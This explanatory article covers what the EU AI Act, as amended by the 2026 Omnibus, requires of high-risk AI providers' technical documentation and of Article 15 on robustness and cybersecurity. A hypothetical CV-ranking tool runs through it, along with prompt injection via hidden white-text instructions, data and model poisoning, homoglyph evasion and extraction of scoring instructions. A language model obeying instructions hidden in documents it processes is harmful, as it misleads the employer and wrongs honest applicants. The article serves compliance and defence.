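# What the EU AI Act's technical documentation rules require on security

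## What are high-risk AI systems, and when do the documentation rules apply to them?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and those for high-risk systems have not started yet. A company's duties depend on what its system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, the official overview of the law, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. A few practices, such as social scoring, are illegal. Most systems are in the lowest level, with few or no duties, and limited-risk systems are one level above. High-risk AI systems, the remaining level, have to meet the Act's full requirements because a failure could damage someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

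The Act is structured as a product-safety law, like the EU's rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. A company must show that its product meets a list of requirements before the first sale. The company can breach the Act just by selling a system without this evidence, even if the system has never harmed anyone. In a lawsuit over a harmful product, by contrast, a court decides who should pay for an injury that has already happened.

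The evidence goes into the technical documentation ("the file"). Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reprints the current wording of Article 11, which requires the provider to draw up the file before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The file must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements and contain the information authorities need to check this. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. One of the requirements, Article 15, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the provider's account of how the system withstands an attack belongs in the file.

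### The two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 contains the test for high-risk status, and Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* has the amended text. There are two ways in.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is through existing product law. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU laws on particular kinds of product, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant product law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The maker of a surgical robot already has to satisfy the law on medical devices. The AI Act adds requirements for AI risks, such as unpredictable behaviour and openness to attack, and the maker documents compliance with both laws in a single file.

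In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed this route. It is called the Omnibus, after the words "Digital Omnibus on AI" in its full name. Software that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In the surgical robot, software that halts the arm near an artery would presumably count, and software that rearranges the surgeon's screen for comfort would not. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I whose products stay largely outside the Act, so a factory robot is no longer a good example of a high-risk system under the Act. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

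The other route depends only on how the system is used. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Point 4(a) covers recruitment systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment. A provider who relies on this exemption must write down its reasoning before sale and give it to the authorities on request. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them.

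### A tool that ranks job applicants

In a hypothetical example, a software company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool uses a language model that an AI developer trained and sells to the company. When an application arrives, the tool extracts the text of the CV and sends it to the model with the job description and an instruction to score the candidate from 0 to 100. It then sorts the applicants by score. A recruiter sees the ranking and decides whom to interview.

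One applicant adds a line to their CV in white letters on a white background, telling the model to give this candidate a very high score. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the text extracted for the model includes the hidden line. The model cannot reliably distinguish the company's instructions from instructions inside the document. If it follows the hidden line, a weak candidate rises to the top and a better one may never get an interview. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the applicant can do it just by submitting a CV, without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

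The tool is almost certainly high-risk. It evaluates candidates, which point 4(a) covers, and the exemption probably doesn't apply because the tool scores people on their personal data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) support this reading. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, lists matching tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among the draft's high-risk examples. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission also confirms in the draft that human involvement does not change the classification, so the recruiter's role does not exempt the tool. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but a provider would be unwise to rely on a different reading here.

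### Who has to do what

The software company is the tool's provider. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must write the file. The employer is the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The developer of the language model is a supplier to the provider, and Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

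Data Protection Report notes that an employer takes on the provider's duties if it builds its own agent for screening CVs or puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk tool.

Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider does this alone or with a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. Once the system is on sale, a national market surveillance authority, which checks products on the market, can demand the technical documentation.

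The requirements are general. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without giving a figure. The detail should come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a law. Providers don't have to follow them, but once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the requirements it covers. This is called presumption of conformity. Without it, the company behind the ranking tool has to make its own case that its defences against hidden instructions are appropriate, and an authority may disagree.

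The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and shows the rest as still in development.

### The postponement

The rules do not apply yet, largely because the standards are missing. Under the original Act, the requirements would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. The Omnibus postponed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Articles 11 and 15 along with the other duties of providers and deployers. The ranking tool falls under the December 2027 date, so nobody needs a file for such a tool before then.

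EU legislators explained the delay in recital 40. Standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and keeping the old date risked a significant rise in compliance costs. The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so providers' duties will begin on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

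According to the Official Journal, which is authoritative, Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The European Parliament's timeline gives the adoption date as 29 May, which looks like a slip for June. The Omnibus is dated 8 July, appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Copies of the Act from before 27 July show the wrong dates. The version to read is the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 or a later one, which merges the amendments into the original.

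Systems already on sale get more than a delay. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 makes the first unit decisive. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of its ranking tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same tool to new customers in 2029 without ever writing a file. (Systems for public authorities are an exception, and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

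It is unclear how much change ends this exemption. According to the recital, the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", yet the full duties start only with a "significant change", and the recital gives no example of one. A company that wants to replace the language model in its tool with a newer one would need to ask its lawyers whether doing so ends the exemption.

### What the Omnibus did to the file

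The amendments to the documentation rules are modest. The main one lets more companies use a simplified form. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) could already supply the Annex IV information on such a form, which the Commission was to design for small and micro firms. The amended Article 11(1) extends this option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of an SME but still face similar administrative burdens. The form must now suit all these companies, and notified bodies must accept it. Article 11 sets no deadline for the Commission to produce it.

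The form makes the information easier to present, but a small company still has to cover the elements of Annex IV and demonstrate compliance in its file. If the maker of the ranking tool has twelve employees, its defences against hidden text in CVs must meet the same Article 15 requirements as a large competitor's.

The rules for the plan to monitor a system after sale, which is part of the file, have also changed. The Commission could previously impose a common template for this plan. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the file becomes compulsory for Annex III systems.

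The legislators did not change Annex IV or Article 15, but the Commission could still alter what both require in practice. Article 11(3) lets it amend Annex IV to keep pace with technical progress. For AI in Annex I products, a new power in Article 2(13) also lets it limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including those on documentation and cybersecurity, where the product law already protects people at least as well. It must adopt those limits by 2 August 2027. The maker of a surgical robot might therefore have lighter AI Act duties, but the maker of the ranking tool, an Annex III system, cannot benefit unless the tool also falls under an Annex I product law.

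Critics have attacked the Omnibus from opposite sides. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, argues that the amendments weaken the Act and roll back safeguards before those safeguards apply.

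Raposo's description fits the security documentation better, because a provider who completes a file in December 2027 will work from the same Annex IV and Article 15 as one who had done so in August 2026. Whether leaving these requirements unchanged is a failure depends on whether they were too heavy to begin with. The legislators had the narrower aim of allowing time to finish the standards, and the delay helps if that work is completed. EDRi's complaint is stronger for systems that companies put on sale during the extra sixteen months, since these can stay outside the Act as long as nobody significantly changes their design.

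## What must the technical documentation say about security, and who reads it?

Annex IV has nine points, and only one line in them mentions cybersecurity. In the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the official online text, point 2(h) reads in full "cybersecurity measures put in place". A provider who answered only that line would leave out most of what an authority needs to judge how a system withstands an attack, which is spread across the other points.

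The table lists the points that relate to security, using the CV-ranking tool as the example. The documentation must cover each point only as far as it applies to the system.

| Point | What the provider must supply | Security content for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a)–(d) | Intended purpose, version, links to other systems, update requirements, forms of sale | The channels through which a CV or a command can reach the tool |
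| 1(h) | Instructions for use | The level of security an employer can expect |
| 2(a) | Development steps, including pre-trained systems from third parties | Which language model the company bought and how it adapted it |
| 2(b) | Design choices, assumptions and trade-offs | The assumption that some applicants will cheat, and what stopping them costs |
| 2(c) | Architecture | The path from uploaded file to score, including the step where hidden text reaches the model |
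| 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of data, where relevant | Whether an outsider could have tampered with the data |
| 2(e) and 3 | Human oversight, limits of performance, foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk | Known ways to mislead the tool, and what a recruiter could notice |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | A scheduled model update and its effect on the defences |
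| 2(g) | Test procedures, metrics, logs and signed reports | Robustness results and, on one reading, the results of attack tests |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Text filters, access controls |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why the share of successful attacks, say, is a sensible measure |
| 5 | The risk management system | The attacks the company considered and the risk it accepted |
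| 6 | Relevant changes over the lifecycle | New filters, new model versions |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the provider's own solutions | The case for the defences where no standard exists |
| 8 | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The company's formal statement that the tool complies |
| 9 | The post-market monitoring system and plan | How the company will find out about new attacks |

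The intended purpose also matters for security. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Annex IV* includes the Act's definition of the term, which covers uses described in the provider's sales material. If the company advertises its tool for sorting thousands of applications with hardly any human attention, it has to secure the tool under those conditions.

Point 5 probably calls for the most thought. It refers to Article 9, which requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. Where the provider cannot eliminate a risk, it must add controls and inform the deployer. It must then judge the residual risk to be acceptable. It is now foreseeable that applicants will hide instructions in their CVs, so a file for the ranking tool that doesn't mention this would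 be clearly incomplete.

### Filling in the headings

Annex IV lets the provider decide how much to write under each heading. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide with suggestions. The guide came out of a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together before those requirements applied. It has no legal force. It also predates the Omnibus, so it reprints the old version of Article 11, but its advice on Annex IV still fits because the annex has not changed.

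AESIA goes well beyond the annex's wording on software versions. It recommends listing every library and third-party component, open-source or commercial, with its version and the dates the provider added and updated it. It also recommends keeping a history that links these components to each release of the AI system. If someone finds a flaw in the library that extracts text from PDF files, the maker of the ranking tool can look up which of its releases contain that library.

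If the provider uses a pre-trained model from another company, AESIA wants it to say why it chose the model, what it has done about the model's risks, and whether the supplier developed the model with high-risk uses in mind. In its guide, AESIA also asks the provider to describe the architecture, including servers, databases and network connections, and to say whether it keeps its development environment separate from the live system. Each data set gets a datasheet, a short structured description that records whether the data came from public sources, third parties or the provider's own systems. An authority worried about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, would start with these datasheets.

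AESIA also gives an example of how to record a trade-off. The provider of a system that decides who receives public aid accepts slightly more wrongful approvals to avoid refusing families who qualify. The provider should document why it had to compromise, how it did so technically, and what the consequences are. The company could use the same format for the ranking tool. A filter that rejects every CV containing invisible text blocks the attack, but it also rejects honest applicants whose word processor left some behind. Point 2(b) requires the company to document how strict it decides to make the filter.

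According to AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Commission working group will use the Spanish guides as a basis for European ones. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 but sets no deadline.

### Tests for robustness, a list for cybersecurity?

For accuracy and robustness (roughly, how well a system copes with errors and unusual conditions), point 2(g) requires the provider to document the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics, and to include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. For cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate attacks, point 2(h) requires the provider to state only which measures it has put in place.

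A list of measures can be accurate without showing that any of them work. Under 2(h), the maker of the ranking tool could write that its software removes white text before passing a CV to the language model. An entry of the kind 2(g) requires would be much more useful to an authority, because it would include how many doctored CVs the company tried, how many still changed the score, who ran the test and when.

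The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because 2(g) also covers metrics for "compliance with other relevant requirements set out in Chapter III, Section 2". That section (Articles 8 to 15) includes the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15, so 2(g), read literally, covers cybersecurity metrics too.

A provider could object that 2(h) is the specific rule for cybersecurity and that 2(g) does not cover it. Point 2(g) names accuracy and robustness, while cybersecurity, the third subject of Article 15, has its own line in 2(h). Article 15(2) similarly requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but does not name cybersecurity. Perhaps the legislators thought that security could be described but not easily measured.

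Still, the wider reading seems better, mainly because of two other articles in the consolidated text that Eduverse reprints. Under Article 9(6), testing must ensure that the system complies with the requirements of the whole section, and under Article 9(8), the provider must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand. One such threshold might be that no more than one hidden instruction in a hundred changes a score. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested the system, so the provider has to test cybersecurity. Because point 1(h) puts those instructions in the file, some result has to appear there whatever 2(g) means. The wider reading also does not make 2(h) redundant, because describing a defence is different from testing it.

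Even on the wider reading, point 2(g) doesn't set a standard of testing. It covers the metrics the provider used and the reports it has, but doesn't specify how many attacks to run or how skilled the attacker must be. If the company ran twenty doctored CVs through its tool one afternoon and an engineer signed the results, it would have something to file. No court has decided whether so little testing could demonstrate the "appropriate" level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires. A provider that relied on the narrow reading of 2(g) and ran no attack tests would be taking a considerable risk.

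### When there is no standard to cite

Point 7 requires the provider to list the harmonised standards it has applied, in full or in part, if the Official Journal has published their references. A provider that has applied none must instead give "a detailed description of the solutions adopted" to meet the requirements and list any other standards and technical specifications it used.

This second half of point 7 matters a great deal because most of the standards are unfinished. It covers every requirement in the section, so the documentation needs a long answer on security even though 2(h) seems to ask for a short one. The company behind the ranking tool would have to explain how it tries to keep the model from following instructions in a CV and how that meets Article 15. It might add that it follows ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. That is useful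 evidence, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity, because ISO/IEC 27001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

The wording of point 7 leaves a gap. If the Official Journal cites a standard on quality management but none on cybersecurity, a company that applies the quality-management standard can no longer say it has applied no harmonised standard. On a very literal reading, it would then not have to provide the detailed description at all, even for cybersecurity. This is very unlikely to be the intention, because Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance with every requirement, and following a quality-management standard does not show how a system handles hidden text in CVs. A sensible approach is to apply point 7 requirement by requirement and describe in detail whatever the cited standards do not cover. The same applies to a provider who follows only part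 of a standard.

Once a cybersecurity standard exists, providers could shorten this part of the file by citing the standard in place of some of the explanation. How much they could cut depends on what the standard requires them to record.

### Turning the law into checks

A reader of the file also needs a way to check it. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the Act's requirements into a list of things an assessor can verify. They sorted the obligations under eleven headings. Seven come from the ethics guidelines of an expert group that advised the Commission, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They then divided the obligations into 48 smaller requirements and searched international standards, data protection law, an audit manual and similar sources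 for a way to verify each one. Where those gave too little detail, they turned to research papers.

This produced 66 verification activities. The researchers classed each as either a control, which looks at procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. They also recorded whether each activity examines the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product.

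The list contains 53 controls and 13 tests. Five of the tests concern Article 15, including stress testing, deliberate fault injection and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The only activity listed for robustness to attacks is checking whether red teaming takes place. The list doesn't set a number of attempts or a success rate above which a system fails. It also has no specific activity for data poisoning or attacks that extract confidential information, which Article 15 names, although the checks on access, encryption and data history would help with both. Four of the five activities under technical documentation are controls.

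Most of the items Buscemi and colleagues found verifiable concern whether a provider did something and kept a record of it. An assessor could use this list to catch a company that never tested its tool against hidden instructions, but it would help less with a company that tested badly.

The paper's one case study is a system at the truck maker Scania that monitors a vehicle's internal network for signs of a cyberattack. The testers attacked it with synthetic data, including manipulated time signals, and the documentation plan includes known weaknesses such as thin coverage of rare timing attacks. The paper reports no success rates, and several entries are recommendations rather than accounts of finished work. Trucks are an odd choice because vehicle-approval law is in the part of Annex I whose products stay largely outside the Act. The researchers hope that a shared list will make assessments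 more consistent across Europe. They did not test this, which would require giving the same file to several assessors and comparing their verdicts. They describe the list as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive.

### Who reads the file before sale

Nobody outside the company may ever read the ranking tool's technical documentation. Article 43(2) assigns the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment tools, to the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its own documentation to see whether the AI system complies. It also verifies that its development process and monitoring match the documentation, then signs the declaration of conformity. It does not have to send the documentation to anyone at any stage of this procedure.

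Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can have full access to the training, validation and testing data where necessary, and can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it runs its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

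Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, can require this, as the European Union confirms in recital 43 of the Omnibus. Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* reproduces the rule for these systems. A provider who has applied harmonised standards may choose between the two procedures, but one who has no such standards to apply, or applies them only in part, must use Annex VII.

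Because the standards are missing, the maker of a face-recognition system has to pay for an outside assessment, while the maker of the ranking tool only has to write a longer description under point 7, which no outsider has to read before the tool goes on sale.

AI in Annex I products goes through the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. After the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Until such standards or specifications exist for cybersecurity and robustness, these manufacturers cannot use this option. A system covered by both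 Annex I and Annex III follows the procedure in the product law.

Self-assessment is common in European product law. In recital 125 of the original Act, the legislators restricted the role of outside certifiers for an initial phase because they had limited experience with AI. The Omnibus now sorts these certifiers, called notified bodies, by the technologies they are competent to assess, with one code for generative AI and another for emerging technologies, including AI agents. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III later.

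The drawback for security is that the people who designed the defences, or their colleagues, decide whether the evidence for them is sufficient, at a time when the company wants to start selling. A company can hire an independent tester, whose signed report would fit under point 2(g), but the Act doesn't require it.

### What authorities can demand

Once the tool is on the market, authorities can also ask to see the documentation. Under Article 21, the company must give an authority, on a reasoned request, all the information and documents necessary to demonstrate compliance. Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. Article 74(13) allows them access to source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient.

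Authorities can check the provider's test reports for themselves. The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, lets them inspect premises without notice, obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An inspector could presumably subscribe to the ranking tool as an invented employer, upload CVs with hidden instructions and compare the result with the company's signed report.

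The authority that does this depends on who made the language model. The company in the example bought its model from an unrelated developer, so a national authority is responsible. If the developer sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office (the Commission's department for AI) would be responsible under the amended Article 75. In such cases, the Omnibus lets AI Office officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order the company to provide access to the AI system and explain it.

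Bodies that protect fundamental rights can see the file too. An equality body looking into discrimination by the ranking tool would ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider if it doesn't have them. Before the Omnibus, the Act allowed such bodies to ask the provider directly. They keep any powers they have under other laws.

A thorough security file would help an attacker, since it lists the defences and their known gaps. Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, guard it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it. If a police, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider of certain systems, the file stays on its premises and only inspectors with security clearance may see it.

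Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file available for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. AESIA's guide gives the example of a hypothetical start-up that keeps the file for its staff-promotion system in an internal wiki, with backups in the cloud, and deposits the access details with a notary for the ten years. If a provider goes bankrupt before the ten years are up, national law determines how the file stays available.

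### Fines

Under Article 83, a provider that cannot produce its technical documentation is in breach even if its system is secure. The authority sets a deadline for fixing this and can take the system off the market if the provider misses it.

Providers can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99(4) for breaching their duties, which include the documentation and cybersecurity requirements. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from an authority or notified body. A company that leaves a failed attack test out of the file it hands over could face both fines.

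The lower of the two amounts applies to small and medium-sized enterprises and, since the Omnibus, to small mid-caps. If the maker of the ranking tool has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fines are €60,000 and €20,000. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces at most €3 million for a breach of its duties, down from €15 million under the old rule.

The Omnibus also made suppliers liable to fines if they neglect the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires them to have with the provider. That could matter for the ranking tool, because its maker can describe the language model only as far as the model's developer shares information about it.

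The same maximum fines apply to AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that, for example, refuses an inspection.

### What the employer gets

The employer that uses the ranking tool has no right to the file, but it gets the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to be concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

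For the ranking tool, this might mean telling the employer that the hidden-text filter works on ordinary PDF files but is less reliable on scanned ones. A recruiter could then check the scanned CVs near the top of the ranking by hand. AESIA recommends that the instructions cover possible attacks on the AI system, along with any security measures the employer must take during installation. It also points out that the deployer is an organisation, so the instructions must serve everyone in it, including the person who uses the system.

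An employer that becomes the provider by putting its own brand on the tool is entitled to more information and access than one that only uses it. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original company must give that employer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing.

The instructions for use are less private than the technical documentation. Annex VIII requires providers of most Annex III systems to upload the instructions to an EU database that the public can search, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Job applicants will be able to look up the ranking tool there, read the warning to recruiters about scanned CVs, and learn from it which format to use.

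## What does Article 15 mean by robustness and cybersecurity?

Article 15 has five paragraphs, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* has the current wording. Paragraph 1 sets the general rule that a high-risk AI system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4 covers robustness, and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity.

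The Act defines neither term. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) distinguish robustness, which concerns unintentional failures, from cybersecurity, which concerns failures that somebody causes on purpose. On this reading, a coffee stain that makes the ranking tool misread a CV is a robustness problem, and an instruction hidden in a CV is a cybersecurity problem.

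*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of Articles 9 to 15, counts eight separate requirements in Article 15 and finds that it addresses a wider range of AI-specific risks than any of the other articles it analyzes.

### Errors, faults and feedback loops

Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. In the ranking tool, an error might be the software reading "2019" as "2010" on a scanned CV and adding nine years of experience. A fault might be a PDF library crashing halfway through a CV and passing on only the first page. Scoring the same CV 71 on Monday and 58 on Tuesday is an inconsistency. The paragraph singles out problems that come from interaction with people or other systems, such as when an employer's HR software cuts off long job descriptions before the tool receives them.

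The provider must take technical and organisational measures against such problems. The article lists backups and fail-safe plans as examples, and recital 75 describes a mechanism that safely stops a system when certain anomalies occur. For example, if the ranking tool can read only part of a CV, it could pass the CV to a recruiter without scoring it.

Article 15 has a separate rule for systems that keep learning after sale, because their outputs can shape the data they later learn from. Suppose the ranking tool learned from recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. Recruiters mostly interview people near the top of the list, so the tool would learn from choices its own ranking had influenced. A slight initial preference for graduates of one university could grow with each round of hiring. The provider has to eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible and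 address any that remain. The tool in the example uses a fixed model that doesn't learn from its users, so the company can simply note this in its file.

### Attacks and the five named threats

Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Recital 76 (reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu), attackers can exploit assets specific to AI, such as the training data or the trained model, or ordinary digital infrastructure, for example by using a stolen administrator's password.

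A provider therefore can't satisfy paragraph 5 just by securing its servers. Jugel (2025) likewise states in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a set of slides from the Commission's AI Office, that cybersecurity under the Act is more than IT infrastructure security, and that a high-risk system that isn't cybersecure is by definition not safe.

The paragraph then names five AI-specific threats.

| Threat | What it involves | Example for a CV-ranking tool |
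|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering with the data a model learns from | Someone slips hundreds of invented CVs, all listing the same training course and all marked "hired", into the company's training data |
| Model poisoning | Tampering with a ready-made component that the provider uses in training | The company adapts a free model whose author has secretly trained it to favour any CV containing a certain phrase |
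| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Altering an input so that the model makes a mistake | An applicant writes "dismissed" with look-alike letters from another alphabet, and the model overlooks it |
| Confidentiality attacks | Drawing training data, model parameters or hidden instructions out of the system | A rival firm subscribes as an employer and gets the tool to reveal its scoring instructions |
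| Model flaws | Weaknesses in the model that an attacker could exploit | The model scores long CVs too highly, and applicants who discover this pad theirs |

The last entry, "model flaws", is odd because a flaw is a weakness, while the other four are things an attacker does. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define the term. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* lists it as the "exploitation of model flaws", which seems the sensible reading. Otherwise every defect in a model would be a cybersecurity problem, and paragraph 4 would have little left to cover.

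Paragraph 5 names confidentiality attacks, though they don't fit its opening sentence well either. That sentence is about attempts to alter a system, and a rival who reads the scoring instructions has altered nothing. Recital 76 also mentions membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set, so a provider should treat leaks as covered.

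Model poisoning, however, may be narrower than it sounds, because the paragraph refers to components "used in training". The company in the example buys a finished language model and never trains it further, so on a literal reading, a back door in that model is not model poisoning. This probably makes little practical difference, since the five threats are a minimum and the general duty to resist attackers still applies.

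The list doesn't name prompt injection, but the hidden line in a CV fits its description of adversarial examples, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The tool is supposed to assess candidates, so a score that reflects the hidden line is a wrong assessment. This is arguably not the same kind of mistake as when stickers on a stop sign confuse a car's camera, because the model is following an instruction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the list suits AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, rather poorly. If the ranking tool could also send emails, a hidden line might make it invite the applicant to an interview, and "mistake" would be a weak description of that.

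### The five tasks

For each of these threats, the provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The Act doesn't explain the verbs, and they overlap, but they can be applied to the ranking tool fairly easily:

- To prevent the attack, the software strips invisible text before the model sees the CV.
- To detect it, the software compares the extracted text with an image of the page and flags any words that a human reader couldn't see.
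- The tool responds by withholding the score and alerting a recruiter.
- The company resolves the problem by fixing the filter and rescoring everyone in the affected competition.
- To control for attacks that still get through, the company limits what one can achieve, for instance by having a recruiter read the top twenty CVs in full.

Some of this work needs people, for example to read the alerts and decide whether to rerun a competition. Yet Nolte and colleagues note that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 calls for technical and organisational measures. It would be strange if the legislators wanted organisational measures for accidental faults but not for attacks. Recital 76 refers more broadly to "suitable measures, such as security controls", and a provider can hardly respond to an attack or resolve it with software alone. It is therefore safer to document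 both kinds of measure.

### Is an adversarial example a robustness problem?

Article 15 names adversarial examples in paragraph 5, which covers cybersecurity, so Nolte and colleagues treat them as a matter of cybersecurity, a reading that is hard to dispute. An engineer might expect to find them in paragraph 4, which covers robustness, because computer scientists often call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness". *Regulating AI Agents* also uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to get around its safeguards.

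Whether a measure counts as robustness or cybersecurity affects how a provider can show compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, a provider may be able to show that it meets the cybersecurity requirement by meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. The recital does not change the requirements on robustness and accuracy. A provider that classed all its work on manipulated inputs as cybersecurity, and relied on the Cyber Resilience Act to cover it, would still have to explain how its system handles unusual inputs that nobody has manipulated.

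The system cannot tell an attack from an accident. Suppose one applicant hides the words "ideal candidate" in white text to raise their score. Another uses an old template from a career coach without knowing it contains the same white text. The system extracts identical text in both cases and raises the score by the same amount. If the coach put the words there to fool ranking software, the second case is still an attack, though not by the applicant. If the words were left over from a sample CV, it is an accident and falls under paragraph 4.

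Whether hidden text counts as a robustness or a cybersecurity problem depends on why it is there, but the defence depends only on what the text does. It therefore makes sense to run one set of tests on hidden text and refer to the results under both headings in the file. If a robustness team considers only accidents and a security team considers only hackers, nobody could end up responsible for the template.

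### Is the applicant an unauthorised third party?

The applicant is neither the provider nor the deployer, so "third party" fits. It is less clear whether "unauthorised" does, because the employer invited people to send in CVs and the applicant used the proper upload page. One could argue that the applicant is authorised and that paragraph 5 is about intruders.

Under that argument, paragraph 5's reference to adversarial examples would cover very little, because attackers usually supply them through a channel they are allowed to use. For example, a person who wears specially patterned glasses to confuse a face-recognition camera has every right to walk down the street. The better reading is that the employer has authorised applicants to submit information about themselves but not to give the model instructions.

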